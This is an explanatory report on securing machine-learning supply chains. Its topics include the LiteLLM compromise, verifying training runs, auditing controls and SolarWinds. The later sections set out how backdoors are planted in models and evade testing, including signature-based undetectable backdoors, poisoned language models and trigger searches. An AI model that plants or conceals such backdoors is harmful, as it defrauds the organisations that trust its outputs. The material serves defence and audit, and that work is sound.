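In October, LiteLLM's own release process published a malicious version. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a file that an employee accidentally published in May. The file contained the master key to an internal tool. The company removed the file but never revoked the key, and on 10 October an attacker used it to obtain a token with owner-level access to all of the company's code. The attacker pointed the release process at a malicious repository, started a release with one engineer's stolen token and approved it with another's.

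LiteLLM normally required approval from an account locked to a physical device in the office. It had relaxed this rule that week to allow more frequent releases, though Jensen and Wang point out that an attacker with the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway. LiteLLM acknowledged that its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" the malicious version. Users downloaded it about 49,000 times, according to an estimate by the security company Wiz reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026).

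Control IA-05, Authenticator Management, would have stopped this attack because it includes replacing credentials after events such as a leak. AC-06 would have limited the damage, since an experimental tool for proposing code changes did not need the owner's full access. In November, LiteLLM moved to the Sigstore method of signing without a stored key. That makes a key harder to steal, but the October attacker did not need to steal the signing key because the pipeline did the signing.

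Users could have detected the malicious change to LiteLLM 1.107.0 by comparing the package with LiteLLM's public source code. Singh (2026) made this comparison in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* and found that a settings file contained a line absent from every public version of the code. Five files differed from the closest public version, but four of the differences were harmless edits that also appeared in earlier, legitimate releases. A tool that required an exact match would have rejected those releases too.

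### Why it is hard to repeat a training run

Some software projects avoid that problem with *reproducible builds*, in which anyone who builds the program from the same source gets exactly the same file. If several independent parties get the same hash, an attacker could have tampered with the file only by compromising all of them or the source code itself. The invoice company could try this with screener 4.1 by retraining it from the recorded inputs and comparing hashes.

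The first obstacle is rounding. Computers store most decimal numbers approximately, in *floating-point*, form, so the order of additions can affect the result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic,

$$(10^{20} - 10^{20}) + 1 = 1, \quad \text{but} \quad 10^{20} + (-10^{20} + 1) = 0,$$

because the 1 is too small to register next to $10^{20}$. A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums among thousands of small processors and may add the partial results in whatever order they finish. The order can also change with the type of GPU, the number of GPUs or the version of a library. Each difference is tiny, but each training step builds on the last, and two runs can end with noticeably different weights.

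Developers can keep the order of additions constant, but this slows the computation. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab gave a language model the same prompt 1,000 times with random choice turned off and got 80 different answers. The server was processing requests in groups of varying size, which changed the order of additions. After the lab rewrote the calculations to prevent this, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the rewritten calculations took 42 seconds instead of 26.

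Training is harder to reproduce on different hardware. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) had the trainer compute with extra precision, round the results and record how borderline cases were rounded, so that a verifier could round the same way. This method produced identical weights on three types of GPU, for models with up to 117 million parameters.

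The second obstacle is that a full rerun takes as much computation as the original. Screener 4.1 trained in one night, so the company could repeat the run before each major release. The developer of the language model that the company fine-tuned may have used thousands of GPUs for months and is unlikely to do it again for a customer.

### Rerunning only part of it

*Proof-of-learning* cuts the cost by having the verifier repeat small parts of the run. In the version that Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Proof-of-Learning*, the trainer saves a checkpoint every $k$ steps, along with the order of the data and the settings. The verifier picks a checkpoint $W_t$, repeats the next $k$ steps to get $W'_{t+k}$, and accepts if

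$$\lVert W'_{t+k} - W_{t+k} \rVert \le \delta,$$

where $W_{t+k}$ is the trainer's next checkpoint and $\delta$ is a tolerance for rounding differences.

Part of the burden shifts to storage. Each checkpoint must include the training program's working values as well as the weights, which takes about 100 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model. A thousand would take about 100 terabytes.

Jia and colleagues wanted developers to be able to prove that they had trained a model, for example in a dispute with someone who had stolen it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, showed how a thief could fake the proof with less computation than training requires. The thief invents a series of checkpoints ending with the stolen weights, then subtly changes the training examples so that each rerun lands within $\delta$ of the next checkpoint. Fang, Jia and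 colleagues (2023), some of whom had worked on the original method, found attacks that needed even less computation and worked in more settings. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, they concluded that nobody could prove such a check secure without a better theory of how neural networks learn.

The invoice company worries more about undisclosed training data than about theft. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines *proof-of-training-data* as any procedure that lets a trainer convince a verifier of which data produced a set of weights. The trainer hands over the data, the code and a series of checkpoints, and the starting weights must come from a random process that the trainer can't manipulate.

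The researchers added a test based on memorisation. A model usually predicts an example better just after training on it, so predictions for the examples listed for a given stretch of training should improve at the next checkpoint. If the trainer used other data, that improvement won't appear. The combined checks caught every attack on proof-of-learning that the researchers knew of.

A small amount of hidden data is harder to find. Suppose the trainer divides a run into $N$ segments and adds undisclosed data to $m$ of them, and the verifier reruns $q$ segments at random. Even if every affected segment fails the check, the chance of catching the trainer is only about

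$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{m}{N}\right)^q.$$

If a verifier reruns 20 of 1,000 segments at random, the chance of including a tampered one is 64% if the trainer tampered with 50 segments and 2% if the trainer tampered with one. The 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used would easily fit in one segment, although a backdoor planted so briefly might fade during later training. The documents might also change the weights by less than the tolerance $\delta$, and then even rerunning that segment would not reveal them.

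The verifier also has to see the training data and the checkpoints. A supplier that considers these trade secrets would let only a mutually trusted third party act as the verifier.

### Hardware enclaves

An *enclave*, or trusted execution environment, is a protected area where a program runs without the computer's owner being able to read or alter its memory. When the program starts, the processor hashes it and signs the hash with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. An outsider can use the manufacturer's certificates to check that a known program is running on genuine hardware. If that program trains a model and signs the hashes of its inputs and outputs, it produces a training attestation that doesn't depend on the honesty of the company's administrators. The NSA recommends enclaves for processing AI data.

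In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) measured how much confidential computing slows language models. The slowdown was less than 7% for most typical requests, and there was almost none for the largest models. Most of the delay came from moving encrypted data into and out of the GPU. The slowdown could be greater when training a large model, which involves constant traffic between many GPUs.

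The main weakness of attestation is physical access to the server. In *TEE.fail* (2025), researchers built a device for under $1,000 that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to extract the keys that sign attestations, which allowed them to forge attestations. Chip makers generally don't promise protection against someone who can open the server. But a supplier that trains a model in its own data centre has this access, so the customer still has to trust the supplier, which attestation was meant to make unnecessary.

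Interest in the technology is still high. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts what would most improve AI security, and protecting AI systems with enclaves ranked fourth in importance. A tamper-resistant hardware module for storing weights ranked eighth. (Several of the authors work for companies that sell AI security products, and they disclose that some of the paper's recommendations could benefit those companies.)

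### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For a training run, the public information would be the hash of the dataset, $h_D$, and the hash of the weights, $h_W$. The trainer proves that it knows a dataset $D$, random choices $r$ and weights $W$ such that

$$H(D) = h_D, \quad \text{Train}(D, r) = W, \quad H(W) = h_W.$$

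The verifier doesn't see the data or the weights and doesn't have to trust the trainer, the administrators or a chip maker. The verifier only has to assume that the cryptography is sound and that the programmers who implemented it made no serious mistakes.

Zero-knowledge proofs of training are very slow to generate. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) reports taking 15 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images, for a network with 10 million parameters. Checking the proof took 130 milliseconds, however many steps it covered. If the invoice screener were that small and used 16 examples per step, one pass over 412,000 invoices would take 25,750 steps, and proving them would take about 268 days.

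Proving *inference*, a single use of a finished model, is much more practical. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) proved a run of a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes, and *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proved a run of the much smaller GPT-2 in under 25 seconds. Running either model without a proof takes a small fraction of that time. These delays are too long for a chatbot, but a company might accept them for a model that handles a few large payments a day.

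A proof of inference shows that an answer came from a particular set of weights. The water company could use one to check that its provider was running the contracted model and not a cheaper substitute. The proof would not show how the provider trained that model.

Here is how the methods compare.

| Method | What it shows | Whom or what the customer still has to trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed attestation | The training service recorded these inputs for these weights | Whoever controls the service | Almost none |
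| Full rerun | The recorded inputs produce these weights | Whoever does the rerun | At least as much as the original run |
| Partial rerun | The sampled parts match the record | The trainer, for everything outside the sample | Storage and a small share of the computation |
| Enclave | A known program ran on genuine hardware | The chip maker and anyone who can open the server | Under 7% for most requests to a language model |
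| Zero-knowledge proof | The stated calculation produced this result | The cryptography and the code that implements it | 15 minutes per step for a very small model |

Signed attestations and an occasional full rerun are a good choice for the invoice company's own models. They cost little at its scale, and the company already has to trust its own training service for many other things.

### Models and data from suppliers

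Most of these methods work only if whoever trains the model cooperates, and a customer often gets only a written assurance. NSA, for example, suggests a certification that data and models are free from known compromised data.

This certification lets a supplier sign without having looked for poison, and it applies only to the day the supplier signs it. If a customer had asked LiteLLM on 15 October whether it knew of any compromise, the company could honestly have said no, even though an attacker had gained access to all its code five days earlier. It is also unclear whether "compromised" covers the blue heron invoices, which nobody altered.

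The certification gives the customer a legal claim against a supplier that knew about a problem and hid it, and a supplier that has to sign one may check its data first. But the customer would learn more from other requests.

| Request | What the company would learn |
|---|---|
| An attestation linking the weights to dataset hashes | Which data the supplier's training service recorded |
| A list of the datasets and models the supplier built on | Whether two suppliers depend on the same source |
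| A description of the supplier's checks for poisoning, with results | Whether the supplier had any chance of finding a problem |
| A promise to report later discoveries within a set number of days | When to withdraw or retrain a model |

The last request corresponds to SP 800-53 control SR-08, Notification Agreements. Mercor, a start-up that hires experts to help train AI models for companies including OpenAI, shows why this control is useful. Smalley reported in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* that Mercor confirmed it was among thousands of firms affected by the March attack on LiteLLM. A hacking group claimed to have taken hundreds of gigabytes of Mercor's data. According to TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*, the company wouldn't say whether the claim was connected to the incident or whether anyone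 had accessed or misused customer data.

A lock file would have protected Mercor if the malicious version arrived as an automatic update, but the company has not said how that version arrived. The public reports describe theft but no altered training data. However, an intruder who can copy a supplier's data may also be able to change it, and a customer can't rule that out from a press statement. A hash taken on arrival can't detect changes made before delivery, so the customer depends on Mercor's records, and its willingness to share them, to find those changes.

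Buying through a reseller adds another company to the chain. Zhou and colleagues note that when a reseller claims to be providing a well-known developer's model, the customer can't verify this without additional mechanisms. A developer's attestation helps little because the customer never receives the weights, so can't hash them.

A small data vendor might agree to all four requests in the table. A large model developer would probably offer the invoice company only its standard terms. The company could instead choose an open model such as OLMo 2 and search its public training data for signs of poisoning, but it would still have to trust the developer's claim that the published data produced the published weights.

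## How do auditors check that the controls work?

A supplier that won't share its training records will often send a certificate or an auditor's report instead. The strength of that evidence depends on what the auditor did. An auditor might report that a backup control is in place after reading the supplier's backup policy, or after deleting a file and asking the staff to restore it.

### Examine, interview and test

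NIST's SP 800-53A, the companion to its catalogue of controls, contains an assessment procedure for each control. The procedure breaks the control into short statements, and the assessor decides whether the organisation satisfies each one. To do this, the assessor can *examine* documents, settings and logs, *interview* the people who run the control, or *test* the control by running it and comparing the result with the expected one.

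An organisation doesn't have to use all three methods on every control, and it chooses how thorough to be. Two assessors can therefore follow the same procedure and reach the same verdict based on very different evidence.

Take SR-04, the control on provenance. Here are four ways to assess it at the invoice company, from weakest to strongest.

| What the assessor does | Method | What the assessor could still miss |
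|---|---|---|
| Reads a policy that every invoice must have a provenance record | Examine | Nobody follows the policy |
| Looks up the records for 20 invoices | Examine | The records are complete but wrong |
| Asks an engineer how to trace an invoice to a model | Interview | The procedure fails when someone tries it |
| Plants marked invoices and asks staff to trace and remove them | Test | Bad invoices that nobody suspects |

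The last test might go like this:

1. Register a dummy supplier and send 60 invoices through the normal portal, each with an invented product name that appears nowhere else. Tell the payments team, so that it can record the invoices as paid without sending any money, but don't tell the data engineers.
2. Wait until the company has frozen the next version of the dataset and trained a trial copy of the screener on it.
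3. Give the engineers the invoice numbers. Ask who submitted each invoice, what the cleaning scripts did to it, which dataset versions contain it and which models learned from it.
4. Ask them to remove everything from that supplier, then rebuild the dataset and retrain the trial model.
5. Search the new dataset, and every other copy that a training program can read, for the invented names. Check that the new model's attestation lists the new dataset's hash.

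The cleaning scripts are a likely place for this to go wrong. For example, a duplicate filter might merge two similar invoices and keep only one supplier's name. An engineer may also have made a private copy of the archive months ago and forgotten about it.

If the engineers trace all 60 invoices, the assessor can be about 95% confident that the company loses track of fewer than 5% of such invoices, because $0.95^{60}$ is about 0.046. This applies only to invoices that arrive through the portal. Invoices bought from the data vendor take a different route and need their own test.

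Even a perfect score wouldn't help anybody notice the blue heron fraud.

### Between assessments

An engineer could pass this test on Monday and break the provenance records on Tuesday by rewriting the duplicate filter. If the company assesses its controls once a year, it might not find out for 12 months.

CA-07, Continuous Monitoring, is meant to deal with this, and it is in all three SP 800-53B baselines. The organisation has to decide what to measure and how often, reassess its controls on a schedule, and act on the results. Despite the name, monitoring doesn't have to be constant, because the organisation sets the schedule. The invoice company might verify signatures before every training run, attempt an unauthorised write every week, and repeat the marked-invoice test whenever someone changes a cleaning script.

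The organisation also chooses what to measure, and it is tempting to choose things that software can count automatically. A dashboard could accurately show valid signatures on 100% of training runs throughout the year in which the padded invoices arrived.

Gekker and colleagues suggest a much more demanding test for companies that develop the most capable models. They want governments to attack these companies' systems, perhaps almost continuously. Their example is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps at least two full-time inspectors at each operating reactor site.

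### What a certificate covers

To certify an organisation under ISO/IEC 27001, an accredited body first reviews the documents and then visits to confirm that the organisation has put its management system into practice (*Guardians of Trust*, 2023). The certificate is valid for three years, with a surveillance audit each year. If the invoice company retrains its screener every month, it will use about 36 versions of the model under one certificate.

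Technology companies often also offer a SOC 2 Type 2 report, in which an independent auditor assesses how a company designed its controls and whether they operated over a period, typically six months to a year. SolarWinds, a Texas software company, told its customers that such a report means "we're really doing what we claim to do". The audit is therefore limited to the controls a company claims to have, so if it has never claimed to check its training data for poisoning, the auditor has no such control to assess.

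| Evidence | What the auditor assessed | Period |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | The system through which a company manages security | Three years, with annual audits |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | The controls for a particular service | A past period, usually 6 to 12 months |
| Common Criteria certificate | One version of one product | Five years, in the cases below |
| SP 800-53A assessment | Selected controls on a particular system | The time of the assessment |

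A customer who receives any of these should first check that it covers the right product.

### SolarWinds

In 2020, attackers broke into SolarWinds customers' systems through an update to Orion, the company's network management software. SolarWinds' filing to investors that December, reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *2020-12-14 SolarWinds Corp Cybersecurity Incident* (2020), traced the malicious code to Orion's build system. The code was not in the source code repository, so a reviewer who read every line of Orion's source would not have found it.

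SolarWinds later found that the attackers had practised inserting code into Orion builds in October 2019. The malicious code, known as SUNBURST, was in versions released between March and June 2020. Up to 18,000 customers may have received it, although SolarWinds estimates that the attackers actually affected about 100.

Orion had a valid Common Criteria certificate the whole time. Common Criteria is an international scheme in which a laboratory evaluates a product against stated security requirements. Spain's Centro Criptológico Nacional (2019) certified Orion Suite for Federal Government v3.0, and sec-certs' *SolarWinds Orion Suite for Federal Government v3.0* lists the certificate as valid from March 2019 to March 2024. SolarWinds (2019) announced the certification as level 2+, near the bottom of a seven-level scale.

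The certificate may have been accurate, but the laboratory evaluated a version that existed by early 2019, and the attackers changed versions that came out a year later. Such certificates cover only one version. When TÜV Rheinland Nederland (2021) certified a later edition of Orion, it wrote that the certificate "applies only to the specific version and release" and that it gave no warranty. A customer who followed security teams' usual advice to install updates promptly would soon have been running software that the certificate didn't cover.

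SolarWinds has also advertised the two better-known kinds of evidence, a SOC 2 report for its Database Performance Monitor and an ISO 27001 certificate for its Service Desk. SolarWinds' *Data Security Certifications Accreditations* describes the certificate. Neither document covered Orion, so an Orion customer would have learned nothing from them about Orion's build system.

The company's own staff had assessed its controls too, and in 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and its head of security for misleading investors about them. The SEC's *Amended Complaint* (2024) describes these internal results:

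| Date | Framework | Result, according to the SEC |
|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | CSF | Data Security scored 1 out of 5 in all three main business units |
| October 2018 | CSF | Of about 300 ratings, more than 25 were 0 and more than 50 were 1 |
| Mid-2019 | SP 800-53 | 21 of 325 controls in place, 198 not in place, 106 in need of detailed review |

SolarWinds replied in *Setting the Record Straight on the SEC and SUNBURST* that the 2019 exercise was a preliminary self-assessment of a few products that the attack didn't affect. It also said its overall CSF score that year was 3, which it called strong. SolarWinds later told the court that the SEC had admitted the company routinely implemented the disputed policies, according to MLex's *SolarWinds moves for judgment against US SEC claims over cyberattack* (2025).

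The court never ruled on that evidence. The SEC dropped its remaining claims in November 2025, before any decision on summary judgment, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025). In *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC said that it was exercising its discretion and that the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases.

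SolarWinds had stated publicly that it "follows the NIST Cybersecurity Framework" (CSF). It argued that following the CSF means using it to assess and improve security, with no minimum score, and it seems to be right. That should worry customers, because by that definition a company that scores 0 on everything is following the CSF as long as it plans to improve.

For the 106 controls in the last row of the table, about a third of the list, the most the assessor could record was that a practice "may be in place". Interviews could have settled some of these. According to the SEC, an engineering manager wrote to colleagues in January 2018 about the company's public security statement that "we don't do some of the things that are indicated". An assessor would have learned more by interviewing that manager than by reading the statement.

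An assessor might have caught the attack by building Orion from the same source code on a separate, clean machine and comparing the result with the version SolarWinds was about to release. As with LiteLLM, harmless differences would have complicated the comparison. But if SolarWinds had made the comparison a routine part of monitoring, it would have had about five months to notice something odd between the attackers' practice run and the first harmful release. Customers could also have limited the damage. Darapaneni and colleagues list measures such as least privilege for monitoring software and restrictions on which outside servers it could contact.

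A training service is vulnerable to the same attack. An intruder who controls it could wait until the program has verified the archive's hash, then add poisoned invoices to the data in memory. Auditors who inspected the archive and the training scripts would find nothing wrong. Retraining the model on a separate machine could reveal the change, if the company can make its training runs repeatable.

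### Do controls reduce incidents?

A control can pass every test and still make little difference to how often a company suffers an attack. To measure its effect, researchers have to compare organisations or accounts with and without the control.

The best-studied control is probably multi-factor authentication, which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Lucas Meyer and colleagues at Microsoft reported in 2023 that it reduced the risk of compromise by 99.22%. They studied business accounts that showed suspicious activity, and reviewed some by hand to determine which ones attackers had taken over.

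The insurance broker Marsh McLennan found a far smaller effect the same year. It compared companies' answers to a security questionnaire with their insurance claims, and those that used multi-factor authentication widely were about 1.4 times less likely to have suffered a successful attack. The strongest result was for hardening, which means changing insecure default settings and turning off unneeded features. Companies that did this were more than five times less likely to have had an incident.

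These two results for multi-factor authentication can both be right. Microsoft measured the risk to one account, but a company may have thousands, and an attacker needs only one unprotected account. Attackers can also get in without logging in. Daniel Woods and Sezaneh Seymour reviewed studies of this kind and concluded that how a company implements a control matters more than whether it has the control. Their conclusion is a good reason to test controls rather than rely on yes-or-no questionnaires.

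Nobody assigned the controls at random in either study. Companies that harden their systems probably have larger security teams and do many other things well, so the estimated effect of hardening includes the effects of those too. Companies also often buy controls after an attack, which can make the controls look less effective than they are.

Better security can even make a company look worse. Suppose 1,000 companies have a monitoring control and 1,000 don't. Attackers break into 10% of the first group and 20% of the second, so the control halves the risk. But the first group discovers 90% of its break-ins, while the second discovers only 40%. The first group therefore reports 90 incidents and the second reports 80. A researcher relying on those reports would conclude that the control was slightly harmful.

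Neither the two studies nor the review measured how controls affect machine learning pipelines, where undiscovered incidents would be a bigger problem. An insurer learns about ransomware within days because the insured company can't work. The blue heron fraud might go into the accounts as an overpayment, and nobody would count it as a security incident. The case for using SR-04 or SI-07 to protect training data is therefore based on experiments and reasoning about how attacks work, not on a measured fall in real incidents.

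### Can an auditor test for poisoning?

According to Gekker and colleagues, many risks specific to AI, including training data poisoning, "do not fit existing audit procedures". They add that experts don't agree on what to test and that reliable tools don't yet exist for many of the attacks.

The remark about poisoning is an informed opinion, and the researchers did not test any audits for the paper. They invited 30 experts to interviews, of whom five took part, and drew up a list of 60 possible projects. At a workshop, 14 people from industry, government and civil society added ideas and rated the projects for importance. Seven others estimated how much effort each project would take. Developing better audits ranked seventh for importance but was not in the top ten for cost-effectiveness. These rankings are based on the experts' scores, but individual authors wrote the discussion of each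 project, including the remark about poisoning, from their own knowledge and research.

The researchers converted ratings of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, which gives a lot of weight to the highest ratings. If one expert gives a 5 and nine give a 3, the average is 10.9, slightly higher than the 10 that results when all ten give a 4.

Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo, three of the paper's authors, work for Irregular, which sells security assessments and audits to AI developers and governments. Lahav and Nevo co-founded the company and own shares in it. RAND, a research organisation where several of the other authors work, had the paper reviewed by people who had no financial stake in it and knew about these interests.

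An assessor can test access controls by trying to overwrite a training file from an unauthorised account, because the correct result is known in advance. No equivalent test can show that an archive contains no poison, because the assessor doesn't know what the poison would look like. The usual methods do work for parts of the problem, as in the marked-invoice test. An assessor could also plant 100 invoices with a known kind of poison in a copy of the archive and count how many the filters remove. If they remove 90, the company has an estimate for that kind of poison but still knows little about how the filters would handle a different kind.

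A similar complaint about ISO/IEC 27001 is that it suits AI badly. None of the 93 controls in its Annex A is specifically about training data, and annual audits are too infrequent for a model that changes every month. A company could also be certified with a risk assessment that barely mentions poisoning. Gekker and colleagues warn more generally that compliance could become a box-checking exercise without tests of real security.

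The reply is that attackers mostly don't need such exotic methods. The October attack on LiteLLM began with a leaked key that nobody had revoked, and Annex A does cover managing passwords and keys. The SEC alleged that the SolarWinds attackers first got in through remote access from a device the company didn't manage, seven months after an engineer had warned about that gap. SolarWinds disputes this and says nobody knows how they got in. Gekker and colleagues also want AI security to build on existing practice. They think ordinary penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break in, is straightforward to adapt to the computers that run AI.

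The invoice company should therefore keep its ordinary audits, since an intruder with an engineer's password can do more damage than a supplier with a portal account. It should also ask its auditor to add the marked-invoice test, which needs no new standard or special tools.

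## What can testing a trained model establish?

Suppose the invoice company's engineers lose track of nine of the 60 invoices in the marked-invoice test, then discover that screener 4.1 was trained on a copy of the archive that nobody had listed. Retraining would take one night, but sorting out the records first could take months. The screener does very well on its tests, so the head of accounts payable might reasonably argue that the company cares about the model's decisions, not the records behind it, and can test those decisions directly.

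### How much a perfect score proves

Suppose a model makes mistakes on a share $p$ of invoices. The chance that it judges $n$ randomly chosen invoices without a single mistake is $(1-p)^n$. A tester who sees a perfect score can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, any error rate above

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because a model with a higher error rate would get a perfect score less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A perfect score on 5,000 invoices puts the error rate below 0.06%, and a single mistake would raise that limit to about 0.095%. The company receives roughly 65,000 invoices a year, so even the perfect score leaves room for 39 wrong decisions a year.

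The rule works only if the company draws its test invoices in the same way as the ones the model will handle, and knows the right answer for each. Its evaluation set meets neither condition. All 5,000 invoices come from the archive, so none are from suppliers who will start billing next year. Any blue heron invoices among them are also labeled "honest", so the test counts the screener's approval of them as correct.

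### Faults that tests find

Tests are still the best way to find accidents. If an engineer changes a cleaning script and it starts dropping decimal points, the next model's score will collapse, and the company will know within an hour. Signatures and access controls would not catch this error, because the engineer was authorised to make the change.

Tests also find *regressions*, cases that an old version handled correctly and a new one gets wrong. The total score can hide them. Screeners 4.0 and 4.1 might both judge 98% of the evaluation set correctly, even though 4.1 has fixed 60 old mistakes and made 60 new ones. The company should look at the invoices that the two versions judge differently. If 45 of the new mistakes involve invoices in Polish, an engineer can start by investigating how 4.1 handles those invoices.

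To catch drift, the company needs to test the model on recent invoices. Clerks could carefully check 1,000 each month. If the model's usual error rate is 2%, they should find about 20 mistakes, and they would rarely find more than 30 by chance. Finding 40 would be strong evidence that something had changed, but it wouldn't show whether the cause was inflation or an attacker.

Clumsy poisoning shows up in the same way. An attacker who flips thousands of labels will lower the score on any evaluation set with correct labels. Some backdoors are also easier to set off than the attacker intended. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) describes language models that gave harmful answers to alternative trigger words as well as the original ones, wherever the words appeared in the prompt. If the invoice screener behaved like this, it might approve a fraudulent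 bill that mentioned a grey heron, and testers would be more likely to find the backdoor.

### Why random tests miss a backdoor

An error rate is an average over the invoices that happen to arrive, but an attacker chooses which invoice to send. Suppose a trigger occurs by chance in one input in a billion. The probability that $n$ random tests include it at least once is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-9})^n.$$

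| Random tests | Chance of meeting the trigger | Limit on the error rate after a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.0005% | 6 in 10,000 |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 3 in a million |
| 1 billion | 63% | 3 in a billion |
| 3 billion | 95% | 1 in a billion |

If a model that checks invoices made no errors in a million tests, the company using it could truthfully report an error rate below three in a million, but a fraudulent supplier would still need only one invoice that the model wrongly accepts.

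Standard benchmarks have the same weakness. The poisoned models in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), like those of Hu and colleagues, did about as well as clean ones. They lost less than 1% on MT-Bench, a common test of conversational ability.

Instead of choosing inputs at random, testers could take one fraudulent invoice, add every possible two-word phrase to the reference line in turn, and see whether the model ever approves it. A vocabulary of 20,000 words gives 400 million phrases, which would take 46 days to test at 100 per second. Testing every three-word phrase at the same rate would take about 2,500 years.

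A much better search uses the archive, because a trigger planted through a supplier's invoices must appear in them. For each supplier, the company could list the phrases that appear far more often in that supplier's invoices than in anyone else's, add each phrase to some known frauds, and see whether the model's decision changes. Testing 20 phrases from each of 3,000 suppliers on 100 frauds would take 6 million tests, or about 17 hours. This search would very probably find "blue heron". It would also flag some innocent phrases, such as the name of a supplier that has never cheated, so someone would have to review the results.

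The company can run this search only if it has records of which supplier sent each invoice, and it was hoping to do without those records. The search also would not find a backdoor in the language model that the company fine-tuned, because the trigger would be in another developer's data.

### A backdoor that no practical test can find

So far the attacker has been an outsider who slips bad examples into the data, but whoever trains the model can do more. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on its own data and finds it accurate. But the trainer has kept a secret key, and sells applicants instructions for changing a few digits of the amount they request so that the model approves them.

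To define such a backdoor, the researchers compare two procedures. The honest one, Train, produces a classifier $h$ that answers 1 or −1. The dishonest one, Backdoor, produces a classifier $\tilde h$ and a key $bk$. A third procedure, Activate, uses the key to turn any input $x$ into a very similar input $x'$ that gets the opposite answer:

$$x' = \text{Activate}(x; bk), \qquad \tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x).$$

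The backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient algorithm can tell the output of Backdoor from the output of Train. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which excludes trying every possible input. In the *black-box* version, the tester can only submit inputs and see the answers. In the *white-box* version, the tester also has the model's full description, including its weights.

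The black-box construction uses digital signatures. The trainer treats each input as a message $m$ followed by some unimportant detail $z$, such as the last few digits of each number, and adds a signature check to the model:

$$\tilde h(m, z) = \begin{cases} -h(m, z) & \text{if } \text{Verify}(pk, m, z) \text{ accepts} \\ h(m, z) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Someone with the private key can sign $m$ and write the signature into $z$. Anyone else who found an input on which $\tilde h$ and $h$ differ would have forged a signature. A loan form may not have much room for a signature, but a scanned invoice has millions of pixels whose shade could change slightly without anyone noticing.

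This works for any classifier, provided that *one-way functions* exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but nearly all modern cryptography depends on them. If they do, practical black-box testing cannot rule out a backdoor of this kind. Copying the trigger also doesn't work. A clerk who noticed "blue heron" could put the phrase on other invoices, but could not use the signature from one invoice to sign another.

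The construction doesn't hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights. The bank might find the check and realise that the model had a backdoor, but it still couldn't produce an input that triggered the backdoor.

For the white-box version, Goldwasser and colleagues had to use much simpler models. In one construction, the network has a single hidden layer, which the training procedure fills with random numbers and never adjusts. The dishonest trainer replaces these with numbers that look random but contain a hidden pattern. Telling the two sets of numbers apart would require solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are too hard.

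| | Signature construction | Random-number construction |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Any classifier | Simple networks with a random, untrained layer |
| What the tester can see | Answers only | Answers, weights and training data |
| What has to be true | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Can others copy the trigger? | No | Yes, after seeing one |

Large language models fall between the two columns. Their developers train every layer, so the white-box proof doesn't apply to them. The researchers call the white-box construction a proof of concept and left open whether a backdoor could combine the strengths of both constructions. An auditor with a language model's weights may therefore be able to find any backdoor in it, but nobody has proved that. An auditor without the weights is very unlikely to find a backdoor planted by a skilled trainer.

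In the random-number construction, the trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A training attestation or a zero-knowledge proof would miss this unless it also covered where those numbers came from. The customer can prevent this tampering by supplying the random numbers itself. Fine-tuning is a less reliable remedy, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer can convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives identical answers and doesn't change under *gradient descent*, the usual method of training and fine-tuning.

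### Why a data poisoner has less power

The blue heron supplier never touches the screener's weights, so it can't add a signature check. It can only supply examples from which the model learns a rule, and this limits the kind of backdoor it can plant. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who plants a backdoor only through the labels of poisoned data cannot make the trigger rule cryptographically hard to reconstruct.

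If training on $m$ labelled examples produces a model that follows the attacker's rule, then the training procedure can learn that rule from $m$ examples. A defender with $m$ examples of the same kind can run the same procedure and learn it too. If a rule is too complicated for any practical procedure to learn from examples, the victim's training run can't learn it either, so the attack fails.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the poisoned models followed it with 86–94% accuracy on new lists, and a defender's reconstruction was 85–93% accurate. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using a secret key, the poisoned models and the defender's reconstruction were both right about half the time, no better than guessing. In that case, the models had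 memorised many of their training examples but had not learned a rule that worked on new ones.

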